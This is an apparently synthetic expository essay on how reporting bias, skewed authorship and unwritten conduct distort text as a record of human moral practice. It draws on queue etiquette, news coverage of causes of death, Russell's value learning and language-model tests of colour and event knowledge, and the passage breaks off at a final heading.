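# Reporting bias and skewed authorship in text as a record of human moral practice

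## How writing can misrepresent moral life

Historians, social scientists and the engineers who build language models all use text to learn how people treat one another, but text is a selective source. People write more readily about the unusual and the blameworthy than about the ordinary, some groups write far more than others, and there is much conduct that nobody thinks worth mentioning. Here, *moral practice* means what people do in situations that bear on right and wrong, including habits they never put into words. The *written record* means all surviving text, from archives and books to web pages and posts.

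On an ordinary day, thousands of people across a city wait their turn in bank queues and write nothing about it. If one man pushes in, somebody may post a complaint. Anyone who knew queues only from such posts would wrongly conclude that most people push in.

People waiting in line follow rules that very few of them could recite. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) describes a surprisingly complex set of unwritten rules and exceptions, which hold among strangers without any help from the law. Allon and Hanany's *Cutting in Line* (2012), a mathematical study of queue-jumping, gives some of the exceptions. Travellers about to miss a flight ask to go ahead at airport security, and a paediatrician in Haifa put up a sign asking people to let urgent cases through. In a line for a rationed product, a request to go ahead gets an angry refusal. Patients in an emergency room hardly expect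 an orderly queue at all, as the psychologist Nick Haslam points out in Pursuit's *Now we know*.

### Three distortions

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. The term comes from Gordon and Van Durme (2013). *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* criticises computer systems that collected general knowledge by counting statements in text, on the assumption that whatever people mention often must be common. Gordon and Van Durme argue that writers try to be informative and interesting, so they leave out what readers already take for granted. Even if every complaint about a queue-jumper is accurate, a collection of them will still mislead readers about how common queue-jumping is, because people write about it much more readily than about an orderly queue.

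People who depend on what others say about a subject also miss what those others leave out. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), a study of language models' knowledge of everyday events, cites work finding that blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals match the limited information about colour in sighted people's speech.

Authorship skew is the gap between who lives in a society and who writes its surviving text. Someone who complains online about a queue has a phone, a free evening and the habit of posting, and writes in a language that the platform's readers understand. Many other people in the line lack at least one of these. The skew matters for moral content because groups differ in what they expect. According to *Waiting in Line Around the World*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, people in some countries expect to mill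 around and jockey for position, while in others the lack of an orderly line could permanently damage a brand. If most posts about queues came from the orderly countries, a reader would mistake "first come, first served" for a universal rule.

Writers on this subject often describe the over-represented groups as WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) used the acronym to criticize psychology's reliance on research subjects from these groups. It cites a count of articles in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries with about 12% of the world's population. It also found that people from these societies often gave unusual results compared with others, including on fairness and moral reasoning, so in many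 areas they were a poor stand-in for everyone else. Other researchers have since applied the label to text, but this needs separate evidence, because the people who write are not the same as the people who take part in psychology experiments.

Tacit conduct is behaviour that follows a norm without anyone stating the norm. In a queue, it includes how close to stand and how large a gap may open before the next person asks whether you are in line. Under reporting bias, text still mentions a thing, but too rarely or too often. Tacit conduct may not be mentioned at all, and the people involved might struggle to describe it if asked. Gordon and Van Durme make a similar observation about physical knowledge. People learn some of it by moving around in the world before they can speak and then never state it, for instance that nobody can walk through a wall. Some manners are probably like this too,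 though Gordon and Van Durme's examples do not include them.

Researchers sometimes expose a tacit rule by breaking it. Allon and Hanany recount an experiment, published in 1986, in which Stanley Milgram and colleagues sent people to intrude on waiting lines in New York. The intruder said only "Excuse me, I would like to get in here." Some got in, but the people in line were very likely to object. The complaint in the bank example also reveals a rule through a breach, though unintentionally. "He pushed in" makes sense only where everyone else had formed a line, so the post implies that the others waited. A careful reader can learn a fair amount about ordinary conduct from such hints, but they cover only rules that somebody broke in front of a witness who cared enough to write.

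The practical reason for separating the three distortions is that they need different remedies. A researcher who knows the true rate of queue-jumping can correct for reporting bias by giving complaints less weight. That does not correct authorship skew, which requires text by other people rather than a million extra posts from the same users of the same platform. More varied authors would still leave out whatever none of them thinks to say. The only direct remedy for tacit conduct is to observe or record people as they go about their day.

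### What people do and what they approve of

The word "norm" has two meanings, and confusing them causes trouble throughout this subject. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people in a group approve or disapprove of. They remark that the two are easy to confuse because people usually do what others approve of.

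What people do differs from what they approve of often enough to matter. In one experiment, Cialdini and his co-authors left a large handbill under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage with no bins and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. Every two hours the experimenters either strewed the floor with wrappers and cigarette butts or cleared it of all litter. In the dirty garage 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, against 11% in the clean one. The injunctive norm against littering, which the psychologists note is widely and strongly held, was the same in both conditions, but the visible evidence of what other people had done was different.

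Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built this distinction into a computer system that learns norms from sentences. The system stores how permissible each behaviour is separately from how common it is, and the two values can differ. Their example is cheating, which is quite common although few people would call it permissible. They also observe that speakers tend to express the two kinds of norm in different sentences. "People never eat on the bus" is testimony that an observer could check, while "You should not eat on the bus" expresses disapproval and could not be disproved by counting the passengers who eat.

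A written complaint about someone pushing into a queue is good evidence that at least one person disapproves of pushing in and expected readers to agree. But it is almost useless as evidence of how often people push in. Much of the confusion about what text can teach comes from confusing evidence of what people disapprove of with evidence of what they do.

### Distorted compared with what?

Calling the written record distorted means comparing it with something. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use "bias" neutrally for any departure from a chosen standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the figures they quote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers, a clear departure from their share of the population. Judging whether this is also morally wrong requires a moral standard and further facts about how the profession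 came to look that way. Danks and London conclude that anyone who alleges a harmful bias should say which standard they have in mind.

Text about moral life might represent any of three targets: what people do, what they approve of, and what is right.

Text is a poor guide to what people do, for the reasons above. The number of times it mentions kept promises or returned wallets depends heavily on what makes a good story, so it is not a reliable measure of how often people keep promises or return lost wallets.

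Writing is a better record of what people approve of than of what they do, though still not a good one. Complaining, praising, advising and apologising are among the main things people do in writing, and each reveals a judgement. Skewed authorship distorts this record badly, because the approval it contains is that of the people who wrote. It can also change which moral concerns appear and how often. Psychologists who work with *moral foundations*, a scheme that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, loyalty, authority and purity, would expect a record written mainly by people who worry about care to say little about purity, even if many readers care about it. Writers also often discuss the cases they find doubtful, so they rarely ask whether plainly acceptable behaviour, such as waiting their turn, was acceptable.

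Researchers disagree about whether text can be used to learn what is right, and a dispute over the language model Delphi shows why. Delphi returns a moral verdict on any short description of a situation. Jiang and colleagues trained it on a large collection of such descriptions paired with people's judgements, drawn from five existing datasets that all relied at least partly on the discussion site Reddit. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they present the work as descriptive ethics, meaning that Delphi is supposed to capture the moral judgements people make and leave open what people ought to think. They admit that the word "normative" invites misunderstanding, since philosophers use it to mean "prescriptive" and social scientists use it differently.

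Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reject that defence. They argue that answering "it's bad" amounts to telling the user what to do, whatever the program's makers intended. They also object to the averaging. A description of a society's morals should include disagreement, but a system that must give one verdict merges conflicting judgements into a single answer. An average of opinions at one moment is also no substitute for the debate and dissent through which people change their moral views. They also doubt that the judgements were a fair sample of opinion, because Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, and the annotators of the underlying datasets were largely white and North American.

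The objection about averaging is independent of the one about sampling, and it is deeper. Even a perfect record of what every living person approves of would not settle what is right, since whole societies have approved of slavery. Talat and colleagues' argument still leaves room for text to be useful for moral questions, because much of the debate they value took place in writing, and the record contains dissenters' arguments as well as majorities' verdicts. Their criticism applies most strongly to methods that discard the reasons behind the verdicts.

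A researcher who compares word counts with crime statistics is testing text as a guide to conduct, while one who compares a model's answers with an opinion poll is testing it as a guide to what people approve of. Neither comparison measures what is morally right. A good match with the poll also doesn't show that the model predicts conduct well, because it may be roughly right about how many people approve of honesty and still wrong about how much people cheat.

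### From text to language model

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Engineers first gather a *pretraining corpus*, a large body of text taken mostly from the web. A program called a *quality filter* selects which web pages enter the corpus, so its designers indirectly decide whose writing is included. In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to be helpful. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. People write example answers for the model to imitate, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, or set up rewards for desirable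 output, and further training shifts the model towards what they chose.

The distortions in the record can enter a model at the first of these stages. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of green grass, which writers may seldom mention because everyone assumes it. A model does not necessarily learn to favour whatever its corpus repeats most, however. Models generalise from indirect evidence, and *Event knowledge in large language models* cites studies in which they partly overcame reporting bias. Later stages add the influence of other people. A filter can favour some authors over others, and post-training adds the judgements of a comparatively small group of annotators and company staff, who may correct a slant in the corpus or add one of their own. A lopsided moral answer from a finished assistant is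 not enough to identify the stage that produced it.

The user's question also matters. If a user asks whether it is acceptable to let a friend join you near the front of a line, and names no country, the reply expresses the model's *default values*. If the user asks how most people in Brazil would judge the same act, the reply expresses *portrayed values*, the values a model attributes to a named group. A model can do badly on one and well on the other. Portrayed values have a fairly clear test on topics that pollsters have covered, usually comparison with the World Values Survey, which repeatedly questions people in many countries about their values. A model could fail that test by repeating what outsiders have written about Brazilians, which would be a particularly direct form of authorship skew. Default values are harder to mark right or wrong. A model whose default answers resemble those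 of educated Americans may still describe quite accurately what Brazilians think, and anyone who calls its default a distortion has to say whose values an answer should express when the question names no group.

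## Why ordinary conduct goes unwritten

The idea that people leave out what their audience already knows is older than the research on reporting bias. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher of language Grice (1975) treated talk as a joint activity with some purpose that each participant recognises. Speakers therefore expect one another to contribute whatever that purpose requires at the moment. Grice called this expectation the cooperative principle and spelled it out in several maxims. Two concern quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). Another is "Be relevant", and the rest concern truthfulness and clarity.

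Speakers can leave so much out because hearers rely on the maxims too. In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks whether there is another pint of milk and is told, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply doesn't directly answer the question, but a competent English speaker assumes it is relevant and works out that the milk has run out and more is on its way.

Suppose a woman comes home from the bank and her husband asks how it went. If she says that everyone waited their turn, he will wonder why she is telling him, and may suspect that people at that branch usually don't. Stating something ordinary suggests that it was unusual, so a cooperative speaker has a reason to leave it out besides saving effort. Grice called his second maxim of quantity, which is not to say more than is required, disputable because someone who says too much may not be breaching the cooperative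 principle. But his maxim of relevance would rule out most of the same sentences.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used the maxims to predict what people leave out of photo captions, then checked the predictions against captions used to train image-reading models. They expected few exact counts, few words for left and right, and few negations, since someone captioning a photo of a dog and a cat has little reason to write "there are no parrots". They estimate that about 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection from the web, contain a negation that actually describes the picture, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

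The point about negation was made about photographs, but it applies quite directly to morals. Much decent behaviour consists of not doing something, such as not pushing into a queue or not opening a flatmate's letters. A writer would need negative sentences to report it, and could write an endless list of them about any uneventful afternoon.

Grice's account also implies that people will describe ordinary conduct when they expect their audience not to know it, as parents and writers of guidebooks and staff handbooks do. Written evidence about routine behaviour should therefore be concentrated in texts for children, newcomers and foreigners, and those texts may well make the behaviour look more orderly than it is.

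Much writing is not cooperative in Grice's sense. An editor wants sales, and someone posting about a rude neighbour may want revenge. Like cooperative writers, they mostly leave out ordinary conduct, such as an orderly queue, because describing it would serve neither aim. But their motives also tempt them to exaggerate, which Grice's cooperative speaker would not do.

### Skill that people cannot put into words

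Some of what people know may be impossible to describe, unlike the ordinary things that Grice's speaker could describe but chooses not to. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing that" something is the case from "knowing how" to do something. Harris, introducing anthropological work on ways of knowing, describes know-how as tacit and dependent on the situation. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was scientific research. Nyíri's *Tradition and Practical Knowledge* quotes his view that an art nobody can define precisely can be passed on only by example. The apprentice watches the master and unconsciously picks up the rules, including some that the master does not know.

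A post on the blog Commoncog about the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes two reasons that know-how goes unwritten. Scientists leave some of theirs unwritten only because setting it down in minute detail would be too much trouble when they could talk to each other instead. Other skills, such as riding a bicycle, can really be learned only by doing them. Moral skill probably includes both kinds. A hospice nurse could write down a good deal about how she talks to a dying patient's family if someone paid her to spend a month on it, but she might still be unable to say how she knows when to stop talking.

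The anthropologist Michael Lambek has made the fullest case that moral life is largely tacit. The central idea of *On the Immanence of Ethics* (Lambek, 2013) is practical judgement, which he takes from Aristotle. The right thing to do is often not obvious, and people have to find a balance that fits the circumstances. Someone with practice does this smoothly, "almost without saying". In his lecture in *Four Lectures on Ethics* (Lambek, Das and colleagues, 2015), he extends ethics to greetings and tone of voice. He also describes, with evident sympathy, a view of ethics as a product of experience that nobody can fully put into words or teach in a lecture. Veena Das, who developed "ordinary ethics" alongside him, writes in *What Does Ordinary Ethics Look Like* about the small disciplines with which ordinary people hold life together.

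Other anthropologists have objected to this approach. *Ethics / morality* (Laidlaw 2017) traces it to the philosophy of Wittgenstein, Austin and Cavell, and to the claim that even habitual conduct embodies ethical judgement. Critics ask whether this makes "ethical" just another word for "social". *Ethics without immanence* (2015), Lempert's reply to Lambek, grants that the approach draws attention to the tacit side of ethics but doubts that ethics is intrinsic to interaction. The objection affects any estimate of how much moral practice goes unwritten. If every act is ethical, then every unrecorded act is missing moral evidence, and the gap in the record is enormous by definition. Lambek's argument and fieldwork cases don't show how large the gap would be under a narrower definition.

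Text can also contain traces of skills that people can't describe. Polanyi's apprentice learns from examples, and some writing is an example. A letter of condolence, for instance, is an attempt to comfort somebody. Someone who read several thousand of them could get a sense of what to mention and when to stop, even if none of the letter writers could state a rule. Text still omits tact that people never exercise in writing, such as the nurse's silence.

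### A rough model of what gets written

These arguments concern the chance that somebody writes an act down. Other things also affect how often the act turns up in surviving text, and a rough formula keeps them apart. It is a simplification made for illustration, not a result from the literature. Divide a population into groups, and call each one g. The number of mentions of an act a is then roughly proportional to a sum over the groups:

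M(a) ∝ Σ_g n_g × f_g(a) × w_g × r(a) × k_g

Here n_g is the number of people in group g, f_g(a) is how often a member does act a, and w_g is how much a member writes. The chance that somebody reports an occurrence of a is r(a), and k_g is the chance that the group's text survives.

Take a single group first, with invented figures for a million encounters in queues.

| What happens | Encounters | Chance of a report | Expected reports |
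|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes in | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Everyone waits | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 |

About 91% of reports describe queue-jumping, although it happened in 0.1% of encounters. That share is also a poor measure of change, because doubling queue-jumping to 2,000 cases would raise it only from 91% to 95%. The number of complaints would double, which is more informative, but only while people's readiness to complain stays the same. Orderly queues produce one expected report per million encounters, so by chance more than a third of samples that size would contain no report of one.

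Authorship can also skew the record. If one group makes up 10% of the population and produces 80% of the surviving text, its members have 36 times as much surviving text per head as everyone else (80/10 divided by 20/90). These shares are invented too, but researchers who audit archives and corpora have measured real ones. The group's members may write more, or librarians and web archives may keep more of what they write. Nobody could tell which from the surviving text alone, because w_g and k_g enter the formula only as a product.

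Suppose also that 90% of the prolific group and 20% of everyone else queue strictly in order of arrival, and that both groups describe their own habits equally readily. Strict queuing would then be the habit of 27% of the population but make up 76% of the queuing habits described in the text.

The formula leaves out a lot. Groups differ in what shocks them, so r should vary by group. People often write about other groups, as colonial officials and travel writers did, and how those groups appear in text then depends on what outsiders find remarkable. A single incident can also produce thousands of posts. For tacit conduct, r(a) is zero or nearly zero.

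### What complaints and excuses give away

Text is still good evidence of norms even though it underreports ordinary conduct. Someone who complains in writing about a queue-jumper assumes that readers know the rule. A traveller who says "I'm so sorry, my flight leaves in twenty minutes" acknowledges the rule, asks for an exception and shows what sort of reason she thinks will justify one. If the others let her through, anyone who describes the incident also records that her reason was good enough. Storytellers rely on the same shared knowledge, since a novel about betrayal makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know what friends owe each other.

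A breach is better evidence of a norm than compliance is. People may stand in an orderly line because of a rule, out of habit, or because nobody is in a hurry. Once people object to someone who leaves it, a rule becomes the likely explanation. So a reader might learn more about what people expect of each other from the ten complaints than from the other 999,000 encounters, even if somebody wrote all of those down. On this argument, text is a better record of norms for the same reason that it is a poor record of how often people follow them, which is that writers favor breaches.

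Lambek's work supports both this reply and the case for tacit ethics. He argues that the criteria people use to judge conduct come largely from speech. Once someone promises to show up, for example, not showing up counts as breaking a promise. Marriage vows and even appointments set standards in the same way. People usually say something when they make these commitments, even if they say nothing while keeping them.

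In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) makes a related argument about the norms of language. Speakers who treat something as a norm can appeal to it when challenged, and they correct one another when something goes wrong. He cites one study in which about half of infants' early attempts at speech led to a repair, and another that found a repair attempt about every 1.4 minutes of conversation. Disputes over words sometimes reach court, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit. If people corrected one another's manners a tenth as often as their words, they would put moral norms into words many times a day.

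However, most of that correction happens aloud, and nobody transcribes it. Schlangen also stresses that people dispute norms, and may answer a correction with "Says who?" A passenger who posts angrily about someone reclining an aircraft seat could be reporting a rule or trying to establish one. Disputed norms probably produce more complaints than norms that nearly everyone accepts, so the number of complaints doesn't show how widely people hold a norm.

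Complaints are also poor evidence of how people weigh one norm against another. Someone who reads enough posts will learn that pushing in is wrong and that turning away a desperate traveller is unkind. It is much harder to learn from text what people do when the two norms conflict, in the many cases that end without a fuss. I think complaints can show that many norms exist and roughly what they require, but they are weaker evidence of how strong those norms are and no evidence of how often people follow them.

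### Russell's case for the written record

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has relied on something like this reply. He wants machines to start out uncertain about what people want and to learn it from their behaviour. His method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would explain that behaviour. A domestic robot that watches its owner grind beans every morning should conclude that the owner wants coffee. Written text would give such a machine far more behaviour to learn from. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell called books, films and the web an incredible resource for learning human values: "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why."

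His essay for Edge the same year adds that the record covers people's attitudes to actions as well as the actions themselves. He compares this with customary international law, in which lawyers look at what states customarily do out of a sense of obligation. He later described the record, in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), as almost entirely about "people doing things (and other people being upset about it)".

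The last phrase fairly summarises both the argument from complaints and reporting bias. People get medals or prison sentences for exceptional acts, not for ordinary ones such as waiting in a bank. The comparison with customary law favours text less than it seems to, because a lawyer needs evidence of both regular practice and a sense of obligation, and complaints mainly provide evidence of the second.

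Russell gives a stronger example when he points out that even the most tedious Sumerian and Egyptian records, of copper ingots traded for sacks of barley, reveal something about what people preferred. A clerk who keeps a ledger writes down every trade, however dull, so r(a) is close to one. Registers of births and rents are similarly complete. Reporting bias largely disappears where an institution needed a complete list, but no institution has kept such a list of courtesies.

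Russell acknowledges that the record includes propaganda, fiction and the pronouncements of politicians, and says that a machine should treat what people communicate as moves in a game, made for a purpose, instead of taking it at face value. A forum post, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, raises a different worry, that a machine that learns from behaviour will learn lying, stealing and cheating, which are common in the nightly news. *Human Compatible* addresses this worry by comparing the machine to criminologists, who study crime without becoming criminals. It says that a machine that observes an official taking bribes to pay for his children's education should learn that he wants his children to do well, and help him in some other way.

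That addresses motives but doesn't correct the frequencies. A machine could correctly infer the motives of every bribe-taker in the news and still greatly overestimate how many officials take bribes. Russell's aim is also narrower than recording morality. He prefers the word "preferences" to "values" for whatever a person wants, "from pizza to paradise", and he wants machines to predict each person's preferences without adopting an ethical code. Text could serve that purpose fairly well and still be a poor record of moral practice.

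### Norms that hardly anyone breaks

If text records norms mainly when someone breaks them, the norms most likely to be missing are those whose breaches are both rare and minor. Murder is rare too, but it is so likely to be written about that the norm against it still appears often. Suppose that one restaurant meal in a million includes a diner taking a chip from a stranger's plate, and that one such incident in a hundred gets into writing. That comes to one report per hundred million meals. Much of the etiquette of lifts, waiting rooms and shared tables may be recorded just as rarely.

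In Russell's best-known example, a robot finds hungry children and an empty fridge, and cooks the family cat. Almost every family follows the rule against this, but people rarely state it. In the *Quanta* interview Russell worries that a machine will miss "what's obvious to humans", which is also what reporting bias leaves least covered in text. But people write a great deal about loving their cats, paying for their vet care and mourning their deaths, and a learner could work out the rule from that. A missing norm does less damage when the reasons for it appear throughout the record. Conventions without such reasons, like how long to hold a stranger's gaze, are harder to reconstruct.

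### Correcting for unknown reporting rates

A learner who knew the reporting rates could recover the true frequency of queue-jumping. In the example, reports of pushing in outnumber reports of orderly queues by about ten to one, and a breach is 10,000 times as likely to be reported as an orderly queue. Dividing ten by 10,000 gives the correct odds of one in a thousand. If the learner had to guess the 10,000 figure, any error would throw off the estimate by the same factor. A guess of 1,000, for example, would lead the learner to conclude that about 1% of encounters involve pushing in, ten times too many.

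A learner can't detect the error from the reports alone. Suppose instead that 100,000 people in the million push in, one such case in 10,000 produces a complaint, and one of the 900,000 orderly encounters gets a mention. Queue-jumping would then be a hundred times more common, but we would still expect ten complaints and one orderly queue in the text. The learner needs evidence from outside the reports to tell the two situations apart, such as a count by someone who stood in the bank and watched.

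Silence about a practice doesn't show whether everyone does it or nobody does, because people don't mention either. Few bus passengers write that they thanked the driver, and few write that they bowed to him. A reader who understands Grice might try to infer common practices from what people leave unsaid, as human readers do all the time, but needs other evidence to rule out practices that nobody follows. A single letter to a local paper complaining that nobody thanks the driver any more would show that people expect passengers to thank him rather than bow, though not how many still do.

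More text of the same kind is unlikely to help. Kamath and colleagues found that larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages did not give image-reading models the skills they lacked because of what caption writers habitually leave out. Changing the instructions given to annotators did more. For the same photographs, some sets of instructions produced two to three times as many counts and spatial descriptions as others. This evidence concerns pictures, and moral conduct may behave differently, but the finding plausibly extends to queues, in that some people would mention that everyone waited if they were asked what happened in the bank today.

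Russell suggests a source that doesn't depend on anyone writing, which is the physical world as people have arranged it, roughly to their liking. An alien who visited while everyone was on holiday could learn from carpets that people like soft floors, and from vases in the middle of tables that people don't want vases to break. The alien could also infer from the rope barriers in an empty bank that people line up there, but couldn't tell how many duck under the rope.

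## Comparing word counts with real frequencies

Checking word counts against real frequencies requires a measure from outside the text. Nobody has counted enough bank queues to correct what people write about them, but transport agencies count crashes, registrars record deaths, and almost anyone can say what colour a banana usually is. Researchers have compared such measures with word counts, first to show that reporting bias exists and later to ask whether language models inherit it.

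### Murders, breaths and late arrivals

In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. In a pair closer to everyday moral practice, "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" only 23,997 times. If those counts reflected reality, people would be late about fifteen times as often as on time.

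They also reported counts from Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims, such as "A person may hug a person". Run on books, news, Wikipedia and blogs, it produced the claim about lateness 31,168 times and the one about punctuality 14 times. But breathing overtook murder, 41,215 to 16,890, at least partly because Knext discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. Which of two acts has the higher count can therefore depend on a small technical decision about what to accept as a mention.

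These figures count mentions rather than reported events. Thousands of pages may mention the same assassination, and someone who "breathed a sigh of relief" may be a character in a novel. Gordon and Van Durme had no official figures for hugs or punctuality, so they relied on common knowledge. They did have crash figures for the United States in 2006, and dividing mentions by crashes gives a rough reporting rate for each type of vehicle.

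| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

By this measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The absolute rates mean little, because the crash counts cover one country in one year, while the web pages could be about any country or decade. The ratio between the two vehicles is more reliable, although pages about famous old air disasters must inflate it.

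Reporting bias can favour good news. "Won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. People write about winning an Academy Award over three times as often as about being nominated for one. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people also mention unsurprising things if they value them, and omit unusual things that are trivial, such as a scratch on somebody's arm. This may make moral conduct more likely to be recorded, since people value loyalty and kindness and sometimes write about them even when nothing surprising happened.

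### Deaths in the news

Causes of death allow a better comparison, because officials record one for almost every death. Interest in this comparison grew out of research on how people judge risks. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. People also exaggerated certain causes whatever their true frequency, and could not correct this when told to. The psychologists proposed uneven exposure as one of several explanations.

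Two of them, Combs and Slovic, then compared newspaper coverage with mortality figures in a study published in 1979. In a passage quoted by *Charting Death*, a later web page on the same question, they reported that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides did, but that the newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases together. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long. Homicides therefore got roughly 3,000 times as many articles per death as diseases did.

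The most recent comparison, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), compares deaths from 15 causes with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. The 15 causes accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets hardly differed in which causes of death they wrote about, despite large differences in their politics.

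Acisu (2025) explains the counting in a methodology document with the same title. The analysts kept only articles that used the search terms more than once, to exclude passing mentions such as those in obituaries. They repeated the search on more than 200 American news sources and got similar results. However, the search terms are broad. The homicide terms include "assault", "shooting" and "stabbing", which need not be fatal. The terrorism terms pick up attacks abroad, but the death count includes only the 16 deaths in the United States. An article about the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 could therefore have added to the coverage without adding to the deaths, so the figure of 18,000 probably exaggerates the distortion. The gap for disease is more reliable. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and got 2.8% of the coverage in the *New York Times*, even though the analysts also counted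 articles about prevention.

The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a similar pattern that Isch found over a longer period. Isch collected 823,406 articles about 14 risks, published by major American outlets between 1999 and 2020. Heart disease got one article per 323 deaths, while terrorism got 36 articles per death. Our World in Data also cites Isch's finding that real changes in death rates account for only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. News coverage is therefore a poor guide to whether a danger is growing.

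Homicide is the one serious wrong in these lists with a nearly complete official count, and newspapers over-report it only in comparison with other deaths. Sorenson, Manz and Berk (1998), in *News media coverage and the epidemiology of homicide*, compared 2,782 homicide stories in the *Los Angeles Times* with the 9,442 homicides in Los Angeles County from 1990 to 1994. That is fewer than one story for every three killings, so unless many stories covered several killings, most killings got no story. A reader who counted the stories would underestimate the number of homicides, but would greatly overestimate homicide as a cause of death if they compared its coverage with that of heart disease.

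People don't necessarily believe what the coverage implies. The Technical University of Munich's *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought* summarises a study that contradicts the account from the 1970s. The study found that people did not overestimate dramatic causes of death, and that deaths among people they knew affected their judgement more than the media did. If so, readers can use their own experience to partly correct the impression the news gives, whereas a language model trained only on text would have to rely on other parts of the text.

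### What language models learned about bananas

The first tests suggested that language models only partly overcome reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time estimated the frequency of common but unmentioned actions more accurately than the text would suggest. But they overestimated the frequency of very rare actions, which made the existing bias worse.

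*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) studies colour because people can report what colours things really are, independently of what they write. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". The researchers asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. They then sorted the objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be any colour, such as shirts.

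Writers named colours least often for objects with one typical colour. In the digitised books, a colour word came before the name of such an object 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that could be any colour. The colour named most often in the text was correct for only 44% of the objects with one typical colour. The best language model was correct for 43%, and the language models' answers matched the distribution of colours in text more closely than they matched the crowdworkers' ratings. Models that had also learned from images did better.

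These were small models, with at most 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to shape, material and size in 2022 and found that larger models of this generation did no better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues then repeated the colour test on much larger models, including GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022). They gave a model the start of a sentence, "It is known that most bananas have the color", and compared the probabilities of the 11 colours as the next word.

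For objects with one typical colour, GPT-3 was right 82% of the time and PaLM 81%, once the prompt included five worked examples. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors by PaLM and judged only one, a red picnic basket, to be a clear mistake. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its answers moved closer to the human ratings and slightly further from the word counts. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that larger models would just memorise more of the distortion.

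Without the worked examples, PaLM's score for the same objects fell to 53%. The accuracy figures also measure only whether a model ranks the usual colour first, not how well it estimates how much more common that colour is than the others. Across all 521 objects, the rank correlation between PaLM's answers and the human ratings reached only 0.66. A model could pass an equivalent test about queues by ranking waiting above pushing in, and still be far wrong about how often people push in.

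### Possible events and likely ones

A question closer to the one about moral practice is whether text also teaches a model which events are likely. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues tested this in *Event knowledge in large language models*, which first appeared in December 2022. They gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what to whom. A model passed a pair if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

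In some pairs, the wrong version described something impossible, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". The five models, all without post-training, chose correctly in 93% to 98% of these pairs. In other pairs, the wrong version was only unlikely, such as "The boy tutored the nanny" instead of "The nanny tutored the boy". The models scored between 74% and 84% on these, and human raters scored 95%. The models' scores on the unlikely events rose steadily with model size, but even the largest, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023, did not match people.

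Most moral questions about frequency are of the second kind. A man may push into a queue or wait his turn, keep a found wallet or return it, lie to his sister or tell her the truth. Both acts are possible, and the question is which is more usual. Text gives many clues that laptops don't buy things, since nobody writes about a laptop with a wallet or a job, but it contains plenty of sentences about both honest and dishonest men. These models are old, so today's scores would probably be higher. The test sentences also had little to do with morality, but there is no obvious reason for the order of difficulty to change.

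### What scale did not fix in photo captions

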